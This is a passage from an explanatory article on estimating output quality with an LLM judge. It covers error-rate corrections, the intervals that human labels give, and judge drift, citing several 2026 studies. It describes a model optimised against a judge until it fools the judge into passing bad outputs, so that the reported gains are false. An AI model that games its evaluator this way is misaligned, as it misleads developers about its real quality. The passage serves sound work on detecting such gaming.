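where $m_b$ and $m_g$ are the numbers of bad and good outputs that people labelled. Here the variance is about 0.00093, which gives a standard error of 3 percentage points and a 95% interval from 71% to 83%.

Now suppose the developer optimises the model against this judge, and the pass rate rises to 90%. With the old error rates, the share of good outputs appears to be (0.90 − 0.30)/0.65, or 92%. But if the model has learned to fool the judge, which now passes 75% of bad outputs, the true share is

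$$\theta=\frac{0.90-0.75}{0.95-0.75}=0.75$$

Quality has slipped from 77% to 75%, while the old correction shows a gain of 15 points.

Lee and colleagues show that their correction still works when the share of good outputs changes, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. But the weak judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' study increasingly disagreed with the reference panel, which suggests that optimisation can change those rates. The developer therefore needs labels for the new model's outputs.

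### How far 200 new labels go

Using the new labels in the same formula may still give an imprecise estimate. The judge now passes 95% of good outputs and 75% of bad ones, so $g-b$ has fallen from 0.65 to 0.20, and dividing by such a small number magnifies sampling errors. The table compares the 95% intervals from three ways of using 200 labels, again assuming that the judge has graded a very large number of outputs.

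| Method | Before optimisation (truth: 77%) | After optimisation (truth: 75%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the judge's pass rate, using 100 good and 100 bad labelled outputs | 71% to 83% | 56% to 94% |
| Label 200 random outputs and count the good ones | 71% to 83% | 69% to 81% |
| Combine the count with the judge's scores | 73% to 81% | 69% to 81% |

After optimisation, counting the good outputs in a random sample of 200 can rule out the false figure of 92%, which the corrected estimate can't do. About 50 of the 200 would be bad, enough to show that the judge now passes far more than 30% of bad outputs. These 200 labels are enough to reject the claimed gain, but detecting the real fall from 77% to 75% would take thousands.

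The combined method starts with the share of good outputs among those people labelled, $\bar Y$, and adjusts it by how the judge's pass rate on all outputs differs from its pass rate on the labelled ones:

$$\hat\theta=\bar Y+\lambda\,(p_{\text{all}}-p_{\text{labelled}})$$

The weight $\lambda$ depends on how well the judge's verdicts track the human labels. If the verdicts track them poorly, $\lambda$ is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on those labels. In simulations reported in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found that a method of this kind was much more stable than the usual correction when the judge was poor.

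Fiedler also tested what happens when two models share one set of error rates. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a $g-b$ of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B, barely better than guessing. In one comparison, sharing the error rates gave a confident result in favour of the wrong model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a similar problem in safety testing, where judges validated on one model's outputs did worse on another's. A newly trained model may differ less from its earlier version than Gemma does from Qwen, but its training has specifically favoured outputs that the judge accepts.

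Very small samples can make the correction meaningless. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of film and product recommendations, one error rate was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

### Repeating the tests during use

The judge's error rates can also change when nobody is training the model, because users start asking for different things or a provider updates the judge. *PromptOps* (2026) tested judges whose prompts were retuned on a schedule. When the data changed between retunings, the tuned judges lost some of their advantage over an untuned judge in all twelve configurations, and in some runs they did worse than the untuned judge. Later retuning recovered only part of the loss. Labelling a few random outputs every week could reveal such a change before the next retuning. The developer should also label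 a larger sample whenever the judge, its prompt or the kind of request changes.

The new test should use fresh scores and, ideally, a judge that played no part in the optimisation. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) describes such a test, in which a model revised 40 items over six rounds using a judge's feedback. The gains remained when the same judge rescored the final versions, so they weren't just lucky scores. But judges from another model family rated these revisions only 0.06 standard deviations higher than revisions made without the feedback, with a margin of error that included zero. There was little sign that the revisions had exploited the judge, though six rounds of rewriting optimise a score far less than thousands of training steps would.

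Passing such a test doesn't guarantee that the judge will be reliable later. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) makes this point about corrections to a judge's stated confidence. A correction that is accurate for one kind of task may be wrong for another. The paper's test can show that a correction has failed on a new task, but a correction that passes may still have errors that the sample was too small to reveal.
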